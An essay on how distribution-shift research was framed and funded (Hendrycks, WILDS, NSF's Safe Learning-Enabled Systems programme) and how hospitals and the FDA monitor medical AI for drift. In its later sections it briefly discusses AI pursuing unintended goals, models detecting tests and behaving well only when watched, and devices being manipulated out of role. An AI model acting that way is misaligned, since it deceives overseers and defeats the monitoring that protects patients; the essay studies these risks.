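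Steinhardt has also been open about his concerns. On the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt* page, he writes that he cares about AI existential safety because AI may automate "and then surpass" almost all human labour, and because society needs better tools for understanding and aligning it.

### Authors with no such motive on record

Nothing comparable is on record from the clinical researchers. Zech's team wrote about pneumonia detectors because they were testing one, and the 2021 letter on dataset shift gives clinicians practical advice from people who dealt with such systems. Hospitals were their subject, not an illustration of something larger. Some of them may have worried about advanced AI, but their papers make complete sense without that worry, and there is no reason to attribute it to them.

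It is harder to judge whether the WILDS team deliberately left out long-term risk, because Open Philanthropy was among its funders. But a funder's aims are poor evidence of the researchers' own, and nothing in the paper suggests that they left anything out on purpose. The documented cases of deliberate omission are therefore few, and they come from people who wrote agendas for the field rather than those who reported the failures.

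### Would practice on familiar risks prepare researchers for unfamiliar ones?

Hendrycks defended the strategy as a way to recruit enough researchers. In the Alignment Newsletter, he said that the problems needed thousands of researchers and that more than a third of the machine learning community should work on safety. He thought agendas that dealt only with AGI would never attract that many. He also expected that a community that hadn't learned to deal with existing risks would be harder to recruit against "less familiar and unprecedented risks". He preferred to win people over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments.

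Hendrycks and Mazeika describe how this could work. Datasets and benchmarks turn a vague worry into something researchers can measure. Safety becomes a normal part of the job, and tested methods are ready when a crisis makes people want them. They cite the Internet as a warning, because its designers did not build in security early and its users still suffer the consequences. The example supports starting early, but it less clearly supports starting with a different problem, since early work on Internet security would have addressed Internet security itself.

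Experience with ordinary failures could also teach researchers the wrong habits. Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis alarm, and Epic could release a better one. Amodei's cycle of testing and correcting likewise depends on surviving the mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. A field that became good at noticing and repairing failures would have learned something valuable, but perhaps not how to prevent one it could not repair.

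A related objection is that people tend to solve the problem that drew them in. The colour variation that closed the gap between hospitals on tumour slides is a success to a pathologist, but it offers very little to someone worried about powerful AI in unforeseen situations. The co-author who called *Concrete Problems* a political project also thought that its problems were "not really the right" ones, which is a serious concession even if the agreement it built proved useful.

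Hendrycks and Mazeika also point out that a method can improve a safety score by making a model more capable in general, and that more capable models may bring new dangers. Pretraining on large datasets, for example, makes models both more accurate and more robust. They therefore ask safety researchers to report any gain in general capability along with the gain in safety, and preferably to avoid the capability gain. A researcher who wants to help hospitals has no reason to accept that advice, because a hospital would like a model that is better at everything. The two motives therefore lead to different research, so it matters which one a newcomer has heard.

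### Was it candid?

The near-term reasons were true and sufficient on their own. Unreliable medical software is worth fixing whatever happens to AI in fifty years. Hendrycks also told readers of the newsletter that their community would fail to grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people who worked on them. Baum (2016) saw a common cause between people worried about the short term and those worried about the long term, since both would "face an uphill battle" as long as the field built AI for its own sake. Authors also often leave out some of their reasons, and few readers expect a full list.

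The complaint is stronger where authors chose reasons for their effect on the audience. *Concrete Problems* acknowledged long-term worries and explained why it would not argue from them, so a sceptic could disagree with that decision. Readers of *Unsolved Problems* did not get that chance. Hendrycks published the fuller explanation under his own name, which makes it hard to call the strategy secret, but he published it where people who already cared about alignment would see it. A student choosing a thesis topic from *Unsolved Problems* might have wanted to know that one of its authors valued anomaly detection partly as a defence against deceptive AI. Knowing this would have put some students off, and it might have led others to choose a different problem or design a different test.

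Readers who know that some authors used everyday harms to introduce a larger worry may also suspect this of a clinician who is only writing about X-rays. The 2016 paper seems the better model of the two agendas, since it included a few plain sentences about long-term risk and still won over critics such as Etzioni.

### Concrete problems in real deployments

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticize the 2016 agenda from the opposite direction, for paying too little attention to present-day systems. Amodei and colleagues had drawn their categories from the research literature and illustrated them with an imaginary robot. Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five categories, though not distribution shift, with real failures, including the Uber crash in Tempe.

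Raji and Dobbe's medical case is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson system. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers away from patient records, so the system drew its recommendations from official guidelines and journal articles instead of experience with patients. Its advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a problem of "scalable oversight", which arises when the right feedback is too expensive to obtain often.

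The system also adapted poorly. In 2018 a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a particular mutation, anywhere in the body. The US regulator approved it on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and experts revised the lung cancer treatment guidelines. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. This is also concept shift, because the correct treatment for the same patient had changed. Any method that learns only from large numbers of past cases would have difficulty with such a change.

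Raji and Dobbe say that the programme closed as a result, and that no doctor had felt confident enough to use it on patients. The dates do not fit, because the article they cite for the closure appeared in 2017, before the drug they describe. The lack of patient records is a more plausible part of the explanation, and an algorithm for handling shift would not have solved that problem.

They find three problems with the agenda. First, it neglects ordinary engineering work, such as choosing the task, checking the system and maintaining it, where many accidents begin. In the Uber case, managers could have reviewed recordings of their operators but rarely did, and improving the car's vision would not have changed that. Second, the agenda's categories need testing against real cases. Third, it defines an accident as a departure from what the designer intended, which leaves out people harmed by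 a system that works as intended.

A few hand-picked cases can't show how often accidents have such causes, but the ones from Michigan, Thailand and Tempe support the same conclusion. They also give reason to doubt that a near-term framing automatically keeps researchers close to reality, since a paper can mention a wrong diagnosis and still contain very little about how hospitals work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika later came closer to this view, though they also made their long-term concerns explicit. They drew on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to warn against looking for a single root cause, and listed contributing factors such as weak safety culture, commercial pressure and operators who stop responding to alarms. Raji and Dobbe would go further and give the people affected by a system a say in what counts as safe.

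## How did funders use the argument?

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), one of the largest federal funders of computing research, offered $20 million for work on safe machine learning. NSF justified the programme by the dangers of systems already in use in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million towards the cost for its own reason, and lists the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

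### What NSF asked for

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones, with about nine awards in each of two years. NSF argued that AI systems were growing, gaining new capabilities and entering "high-stakes settings", where a good score on a fixed set of test cases gave too little assurance. It named healthcare and medicine, criminal justice, autonomous systems, finance and high-performance computing. It described no actual failures, such as Michigan's sepsis alarm or the Thai eye clinics, apparently because by 2023 it felt no need to prove that machine learning could go wrong in a hospital.

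One sentence in the call goes further than the hospital cases. NSF wanted to prevent "silent failures" as well as crashes and wrong predictions, and it gave two examples. The first was "reporting unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution", as when an X-ray model is 99% sure of a wrong diagnosis on images from a new scanner. The second was "competently achieving unintended objectives". A scheduling system would do this if it shortened a clinic's waiting list by quietly cancelling appointments, even if all its predictions were correct. Alignment researchers worry about a version of this second problem called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

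NSF did not develop the idea. Its call listed notions of safety that applicants could study: robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe generalization in unseen domains and reliability under human error. The list was open-ended, so a project on unintended objectives was eligible. But an applicant interested only in misplaced confidence could meet every requirement without considering a system's goals. The call did not mention existential risk.

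Other parts of the call also resembled *Unsolved Problems*. NSF stressed extreme events and monitoring for anomalies, and it invited work on the internal logic of trained models. It also refused proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika had given safety researchers similar advice a year earlier. These similarities don't prove that Open Philanthropy influenced the wording. NSF may simply have wanted to exclude projects that its other programmes could fund.

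That could also be why NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, though it gave no reason for doing so. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), which surveys federal research on the subject, lists this programme alongside NSF's existing work on protecting computer systems. The programme thus left out a subject that Open Philanthropy considered relevant to alignment and that Hendrycks had tied to existential risk. When Open Philanthropy gave a separate $100,000 for research on machine learning security at Stanford, it called such work a promising way to make sure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalizes.

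Open Philanthropy had little formal control over the money. Its staff could observe the review and read proposals and unattributed reviews, but NSF ran the process and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy could have shaped the programme only before the proposals came in, by agreeing to fund this call rather than another.

### The first eleven projects

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each, and published a short summary of each one. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported on two University of Pennsylvania projects that December. It began with the spread of AI since ChatGPT rather than with medicine or cars. The table shows how many of the 11 summaries cover each subject. A project can appear in more than one row.

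| Subject | Named outright | On a generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 2 | 6 |
| Vehicles or robots | 2 | 5 |
| Alignment | 1 | 2 |
| Medicine | 0 | 0 |

The two projects that explicitly mention distribution shift are one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison on detecting data unlike the training data and one at Virginia Tech and Berkeley on power systems. The generous count adds four projects on unexpected changes, unknown or uncertain environments, and rare traffic scenarios. It excludes a project on "distributional" reinforcement learning because "distributional" there refers to the spread of possible rewards, not to distribution shift.

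Both projects related to alignment concern generative AI. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check and constrain what generative models produce, partly to "align AI systems with human values and societal norms". A Harvard team wanted theoretical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, and the project's title refers to safety in the "Near and Long Term".

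Medicine helped to justify the programme, and NSF's announcement puts healthcare first among its high-stakes settings, but none of the first 11 projects was about medicine. No summary mentions a patient, a doctor or a hospital. Tucker predicted that a project at Illinois on autonomous systems would affect transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure, but this was a hope about where the results might spread.

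A summary of one or two sentences is only a rough guide to what a project covers. NSF summarized one project in general terms as work on autonomous systems. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes the same project more fully, as work on avoiding collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. A copy of the award text on FindGrants, a commercial grant-search site, adds that the researchers would test their methods on small-scale autonomous cars.

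The Wisconsin summary doesn't mention cars either. But the two professors who lead the project used a driving example when they presented it in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025). A model trained on driving images classified an unfamiliar object as a billboard with 95% confidence and judged it safe to keep driving. The image came from a video of a Tesla that nearly ran into a train. Longer descriptions thus seem more likely to add examples involving vehicles to the count than ones involving patients.

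### Why the money went to machines that move

The researchers' backgrounds explain part of this. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), written after the programme's grantees met in Philadelphia that February, most grantees came from control theory, formal methods (using mathematical proof to check software and machines) or cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software). The report also traces the programme to concern about autonomous systems and robots.

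The rules probably attracted these people. Every applicant had to state precisely what "safe" meant for a system, list the assumptions about its environment, and plan to provide rigorous evidence that it was safe under them. A typical specification of this kind has the form

P_e(the system enters an unsafe state) ≤ δ for every environment e in E

where E is the set of environments that the designer has assumed and δ is a small probability. For a car, an unsafe state could be any position within a metre of a pedestrian. It is much harder to write down an unsafe state for a sepsis alarm, because the harm depends on what the nurse does next, and nobody may know the correct answer when the alarm sounds. For a system with an unintended objective, the designer would first have to specify the intended one, and failure to do that is often the original problem. The workshop's participants likewise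 thought safety was less well defined for clinicians who receive treatment recommendations, and for people who use chatbots, than for robots.

A benchmark like WILDS measures how much accuracy a model loses at a particular new hospital, whereas a specification in this approach guarantees safety throughout the set E but not outside it. The risk from shift is then that the designer chose E too narrowly. The participants acknowledged this risk, noting that methods with probabilistic guarantees rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice, and called these methods brittle under distribution shift.

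Workshop participants did return to medicine. One working group observed that every new patient might be out-of-distribution relative to the training data, so a model would have to determine for each person whether it applied at all. Participants also discussed "catastrophic failures", but on a modest scale. To show that harm depends on context, they compared a robot spilling water in a laboratory with one spilling it in the home of a person who needs assistance, and a single bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that share a fault.

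### The second round, and the end of the programme

NSF had planned another $10 million for proposals due in January 2024. Some of the resulting projects came closer to alignment, mainly because they dealt with language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois. They planned to work on three properties of a language model: appropriate responses to out-of-distribution cases and rare events, consistent answers in similar contexts, and "Alignment Safety". Their medical example was a patient who gets false information from a chatbot and ends up with the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

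This project covers both, or nearly both, of the silent failures in NSF's call. However, Zhao and Zhang used "alignment" to mean that answers should serve the user's objectives and, above all, should not be false or misleading. A model that gives a patient bad information fails by that standard even if it has no goals of its own. The award is evidence that researchers could combine distribution shift and alignment in one proposal, but it is weaker evidence that they were working on the problem that worried Open Philanthropy.

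Much of the second round continued in the direction of the first. CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, lists an award to Tianyi Zhang at Purdue for testing and repairing autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. The award description mentions public concern about a growing number of incidents. The programme for the 2025 meeting, on the *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page of Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, lists short talks by 21 grantees from both rounds. None of the titles contains the words "distribution shift", and the talk closest to medicine is about robots that help older people live at home. Grantees from Utah and Oregon State, which had no project in the first round, spoke about two recognizable alignment topics, learning rewards safely and matching a machine's norms to people's.

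Wording is weak evidence of motive here, because applicants repeat what funders write. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* gives the abstract of another second-round award, on control theory and autonomous systems. The abstract opens with the growth of learning-enabled systems and the need for robustness to extreme events, in phrases taken almost word for word from NSF's call. Its sentence about testing systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" is nearly identical to one in the call. If the call had opened with existential risk, some abstracts presumably would have too.

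NSF now lists the programme as archived and names no successor. The call only ever had two deadlines, and at least two of the second-round awards run until September 2027, so the archiving does not mean that anyone cancelled the programme. The joint programme has not continued in the same form, so Zhao and Zhang, who told Adams that they planned to ask NSF for further support, would have to look elsewhere in the agency.

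Grantees and other researchers at the workshop wanted a larger research effort. They argued that companies give safety a low priority because it is hard to make money from, so government should pay universities to study it. They proposed including researchers who build large general-purpose models and people who study how humans use AI. One of the four working groups dealt with attacks on AI systems and defences against them, a subject NSF had excluded from the original programme.

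### Who paid for WILDS?

Open Philanthropy had paid for work on distribution shift well before 2023. Koh and colleagues credit an Open Philanthropy award and an NSF grant with funding WILDS, and *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) credits the same award and grant. The award was probably part of a grant to Percy Liang, the senior author of WILDS. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 for research on "AI safety and alignment" by Liang and three graduate students between July 2017 and July 2021, and WILDS appeared during that period.

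Funding for work on long-term risks therefore helped pay for a paper that used hospitals and wildlife cameras to justify its research. Open Philanthropy described the grant as one of several to leading AI researchers, meant to train younger people, make progress on technical problems and establish AI safety as a field. The grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thought a better tumour classifier would reduce existential risk. A funder with those aims is supporting a researcher and a group of students, and may be content to let them choose the datasets. A second grant followed in November 2021. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records $1.5 million over three years for work led by Liang, and again mentions a pipeline of younger researchers, this time specifically for alignment.

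Many other funders with no obvious interest in existential risk supported WILDS. Its acknowledgements list DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the US Army's research office, Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Toshiba, among others. They don't include the amount each contributed, so it's unclear from them whether WILDS would have existed without Open Philanthropy.

The proposal for another of Liang's grants made both the near-term and the long-term argument. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, gave $255,160 to the project, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. Its summary warns that a self-driving system that does well in most conditions could do arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster, and that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions no longer hold. It also warns that a system could pass its tests without understanding "the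 human values underlying the desired outputs".

Part of the proposed solution was to choose a model by its worst performance over a family of possible distributions. Group DRO, which Koh's team tested in WILDS, applies the same principle to the training domains. Selecting for worst-case performance can make a model more reliable on any distribution in the family, but it accounts for human values only so far as the correct answers already reflect them. The proposal also included separate work on learning the underlying reasons for a prediction. So the shared project did not depend on robustness and good values being the same problem.

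Open Philanthropy funded a similar mixture at Berkeley. Its $1,111,000 grant for students of Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on both safety agendas, covered robustness, "value learning" (getting a system to infer what people want) and ways of combining different people's preferences. Open Philanthropy again filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. These pages are public, so it did not hide its motive, but WILDS names the funder without giving its reason.

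### Funders with no long-term aim

Government agencies also funded distribution-shift research without a partner focused on existential risk, and grantees gave similar-sounding reasons for the work. For example, NSF award 2504016 is worth up to $528,000 and is due to run until July 2029. Its abstract, reproduced on FindGrants, justifies the research on the grounds that errors under distribution shift can have severe consequences in "healthcare or autonomous systems".

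The project is theoretical. The researchers want algorithms that either make reliable predictions or detect that the new data are too different from the training data and decline to answer. In testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm can reject a whole set of new cases, while in PQ learning it can decline individual ones. The algorithm would supply a proof that either its classifier does as well as possible on the new data or a significant shift has occurred. It would do this without measuring the distance between the two distributions, which is computationally intractable. Such a guarantee presumably requires a limit on how far the correct answers can change, since unlabelled data alone cannot reveal that change.

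Other grantees appealed to commercial benefits as well. Lee and Lin (2025), who worked under two other NSF awards, wrote that shift limits the "efficacy, safety, and profitability" of machines with learned components. They argued that stopping a machine whenever it detects a shift is too cautious, and that it is better to monitor whether the machine is about to break a safety rule. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an NSF award for early-career researchers that also cites rare events and distribution shifts, because engineers struggle to state the assumptions their guarantees depend on.

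The defence establishment has also funded this kind of work. *Algorithmic Robustness* reports that NSF and DARPA each support several efforts in the area. An agency that wants dependable military equipment can justify such work without a theory about superintelligence.

A funder's motive is hard to infer from a project's opening paragraph. Award 2504016 and the joint programme with Open Philanthropy both mention healthcare and autonomous systems, but only the joint programme had a funder concerned with existential risk. This similarity also makes it likely that some of the research would have gone ahead without money from such funders, though perhaps more slowly or with other people.

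### Schmidt Sciences and a different use of "shift"

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has moved much closer to the language of alignment. Its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) asked, among other things, what measurements could give users of generative AI confidence that their systems were safe. It also noted that researchers could so far guarantee only simple properties of AI systems, and NSF grantees would have recognized both the question and this difficulty.

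Schmidt Sciences' current agenda, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, starts from misalignment in the most advanced models. Schmidt Sciences wants to know why training still produces models with "effective goals that fail under distribution shift, pressure, or extended interaction". It also wants ways to oversee systems with superhuman abilities, whose work people cannot check directly. It makes this case without mentioning hospitals or cars. Like the participants in the NSF workshop, it argues that companies have too little incentive to do the basic research.

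Some researchers can appeal to both funders, because the same research can be funded to prevent errors such as a misread road scene or to protect against a much larger danger. Sharon Li, who leads the Wisconsin project, also has support from Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science programme, according to the organisation's *Sharon Li* page. On the Future of Life Institute's *Sharon Li* page, she lists out-of-distribution uncertainty and deep learning in healthcare among her interests relevant to existential safety.

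Schmidt Sciences still uses "distribution shift" partly in the familiar sense when it complains that safety tests often fail under shift, just as a pneumonia detector's test score can mislead a new hospital. But in its statement about goals, the failure is in what the model is trying to do. NSF had listed overconfidence on unfamiliar data and competent pursuit of the wrong objective as separate faults. Schmidt Sciences connects the two, so that a change in the data can reveal a wrong objective that the tests missed. Measuring accuracy might not detect this, because the model could remain as capable as before.

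The two uses can also lead to opposite views of a model that detects a shift. Li and Zhu want a driving system to recognize when an object is unlike anything in its training data, so that it can be cautious. Schmidt Sciences lists a project on "Hawthorne Effects" in reasoning models, named after people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being watched. A model that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, in which case its ability to detect the difference would be part of the danger.

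## What did hospitals and regulators do about it?

Hospitals and regulators responded to distribution shift mainly by monitoring models after installation and planning how to update them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, now treats a later loss of accuracy as an ordinary risk of AI devices, but most of its monitoring advice is still optional. The FDA bases that advice on patient safety, and in 2026 it began to consider safeguards that alignment researchers would recognize.

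### How a hospital can watch a model for shift

*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* adds a detailed procedure to the 2021 letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues. In this procedure, a hospital sets up a committee of people who understand the model and how clinicians will use it. Before the model goes live, the committee can run it silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone who treats the patients. This is worth doing even for a model with good published results. One model that predicted the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients.

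Once the model is in use, the quickest check compares incoming data with the training data. For an input such as age, analysts can sort patients into groups and compute a standard measure called the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (u_i − t_i) ln(u_i / t_i)

Here t_i is the share of training patients in group i, and u_i is the share of recent patients. The index is zero if the shares match. If half of the training patients were over 65 and 70% of recent patients are, the index is about 0.17. A hospital can compute it every day because the calculation doesn't require diagnoses, but without diagnoses the index can't show whether the model has become less accurate. A large change may be harmless, and concept shift can occur while every input looks the same.

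Input checks are most useful for technical changes. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. Its performance suddenly got worse when new data-management software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how the data entered the model.

The alert rate is also available at once. A sudden rise is a good reason to investigate, but as Michigan's sepsis alerts showed in 2020, it can come from false alarms or from sicker patients. To tell which, the committee has to wait for outcomes and check calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the model predicts. If p_i is the predicted probability for patient i, and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the simplest summary is

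observed / expected = Σ y_i / Σ p_i

The ratio of observed to expected events should be near 1. If a model expects 50 heart attacks in a group that has 30, the ratio is 0.6. A model of cardiovascular risk came to overpredict in a similar way as more people took statins, which lower cholesterol. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so it is safer to compute the ratio separately for low-risk and high-risk patients.

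What the hospital should do next depends on the cause. The table summarizes some of the advice from Finlayson and colleagues.

| What changed | What to watch | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner or laboratory test | Equipment lists and model outputs | Check the outputs, then adjust or retrain the model if necessary |
| Records software | Statistics of inputs and outputs | Correct how the data reach the model, and perhaps retrain it |
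| Frequency of a disease | Diagnoses and calibration | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
| Standard treatment | Accuracy and calibration | Retrain on patients treated the new way |
| A new disease or other surprise | Performance and reports from staff | Switch the model off for a time or retrain it, depending on the cause |

Retraining a model requires data from enough new patients with known outcomes. While a hospital collects that data after an abrupt change, it may have to choose between using a model that now performs worse and using none.

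### Why outcomes arrive late and mislead

Fully testing a model that predicts heart attacks over ten years takes ten years. Even when outcomes are known within days, there may be too few to detect a decline quickly. If a hospital has ten sepsis cases a month and its model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the model will typically catch six cases a month instead of eight. But a model that still had 80% sensitivity would catch six or fewer in about one month in eight, so the committee would need several bad months before it could be confident that sensitivity had fallen.

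The meaning of a recorded outcome can also change. When the US government's health insurance agency introduced new billing categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A committee that relied on billing records could have concluded that its sepsis model had started to miss most cases. Finlayson and colleagues suggest defining the disease by clinical signs that do not depend on billing.

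A harder problem arises when clinicians act on the model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of deteriorating. Staff respond to the alarm and halve the risk, so 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40. The observed-to-expected ratio is now 0.5, and the model appears to overestimate the risk because staff acted on its warnings. If the developer retrains it on these records, the new version will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If staff act only on risks above 30%, they won't intervene, and 40 of the next 100 patients will deteriorate.

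Acting on a model's advice can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have an infection and the model flags 60 of them. Staff test everyone the model flags and find all 60 infections, but they test few of the other patients and find only ten of the 40 it missed. The hospital then records 70 infections, 60 of them flagged, which gives a sensitivity of 86% instead of the true 60%.

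A silent trial avoids both distortions, but only until staff see the output. A hospital could keep withholding alerts for a random group of patients to get a fair comparison, though this is hard to justify if it believes the alerts save lives. The model can also change how people work, which a hospital would miss if it checked only the model's accuracy. Some later studies of older software for reading mammograms found that radiologists did worse with it, after early studies had suggested the opposite.

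### Updates that FDA approves in advance

Retraining creates a regulatory problem because a retrained model may no longer be the device that FDA reviewed. FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it asks a manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

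For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector could plan to retrain it whenever a hospital buys a new make of scanner, and to release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of patients. Such a plan suits shifts that people can foresee. In 2018, a manufacturer could hardly have specified the right response to COVID-19, although a general plan to retrain on recent patients might have helped.

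Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, dates the first predetermined change control plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. FDA issued draft guidance on the plans in April 2023 and, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, a final version in 2024. The current version is from August 2025.

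### The draft guidance on monitoring

In its January 2025 draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA accepts the main lesson of the hospital cases, that a device's performance may decline as patients, diseases or data change, and that testing before release may not fully control this risk. It recommends that manufacturers monitor performance and possible causes of decline, including disease frequency, shifts in input data, corrupted records and changes in users' behaviour. It also recommends that they plan how to update the device and inform its users.

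The FDA also gives two reasons why clinicians may not notice a decline in a device's performance. People may have little involvement in each case if the device is highly automated. And when a device predicts a later event, the clinician who sees the outcome may not be the one who saw the prediction. Staff reports, which Finlayson's team relied on, are therefore useful but a poor substitute for measurement.

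The draft is not binding. FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in applications under 510(k), the route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorized AI devices, most of which took this route. FDA can make monitoring a condition for newer kinds of device or those that need full approval.

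Manufacturers' binding duties include managing risk and reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to a report, since a doctor who misses a pneumonia on an X-ray may not know that the software missed it too. Coleman (2025) points out in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after its release. Coleman adds that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, thought the agency could not oversee AI after release without help from the private sector.

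FDA has been slow to finish this guidance, which is still not final nearly two years after the draft. For fiscal 2026, FDA put the final version on its second list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA had moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027.

### Asking how others measure drift

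In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in practice. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) notes that many of these devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked which methods are already in use at scale, what should trigger a closer look, how people respond when performance declines, and who or what should do the checking.

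These questions are basic, which suggests that FDA did not yet know of a standard practice it could adopt. It also treated "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, which blurs the difference between covariate shift and concept shift.

The American Hospital Association, too, told FDA that the existing routes to market left gaps in device monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7. FDA has since started to pay for some of the missing infrastructure. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported in December that regulators had no central way to track more than 1,600 authorized AI devices after release, and that a new FDA contract was meant to provide one.

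### Generative AI and the 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI makes monitoring harder because users can ask it almost anything and its answers vary. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a change in policy. Another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), describes a proposal to evaluate these devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors. A device would undergo a broad set of tests, then have to perform well in more realistic conditions, and undergo further checks once in use.

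The FDA raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. It mentioned repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. Repeating the benchmarks is useful when the model changes, as can happen if a device relies on another company's language model and that company updates it. But an unchanged model will score much the same on the same benchmark however much the patients have changed, so detecting a change in the patients requires looking at real cases.

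In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorized, welcomes the exchange of some testing before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. This is true of some failures, but relying on monitoring moves risk to the first patients. Monitoring also has to be fast and accurate, and it may be neither when outcomes take years to appear or when treatment changes them.

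FDA may not take up the idea. It had already said it might accept later data to settle some doubts about a device, but in practice it was reluctant to do so, according to Lenz (2026), *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. British regulators are considering similar questions. In October 2026, officials from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, joined FDA officials at a conference to discuss frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

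### Did medical monitoring develop apart from alignment?

FDA's 2025 request for comment does not mention alignment or risks from more advanced AI. Neither do the introduction and monitoring section of its draft guidance, or the checklist by Finlayson's team. Summaries of the 2026 paper by Arnold & Porter, Covington and Innolitics don't report any discussion of these subjects. In announcing the paper, FDA (2026) spoke of protecting patients and bringing innovative medical products to market faster.

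As with the machine learning papers, this silence is weak evidence of what the writers believed, but better evidence about their institutions. Medicine set up its committees and approval routes for its own reasons, and someone could work in them for years without meeting an alignment researcher.

The two concerns arguably need the same practice anyway, since both start from the fact that tests before release cannot cover everything a system will encounter. The overlap is clearest in the 2026 paper. According to Innolitics, its proposed tests check whether a device stays within its permitted role when users try to manipulate it, and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action. FDA also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Someone worried about powerful AI would want all of these, and a hospital that learns to review an AI agent's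 actions and switch it off has learned a skill that is also useful outside medicine.

However, a hospital's monitoring assumes that the model behaves the same when tested as it does in ordinary use, and a more capable system might not. Unannounced reviews of ordinary cases would be harder for it to anticipate than a repeated benchmark, so that part of the FDA's proposal seems more likely to carry over to alignment.

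FDA has also suggested that AI developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on a general-purpose model, which device makers could then refer to. The file could include material from the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests). Innolitics's list of what to file includes the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, safeguards, and promises to give notice of updates, but not tests of whether the model pursues unintended goals.

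## Does work on distribution shift help with alignment?

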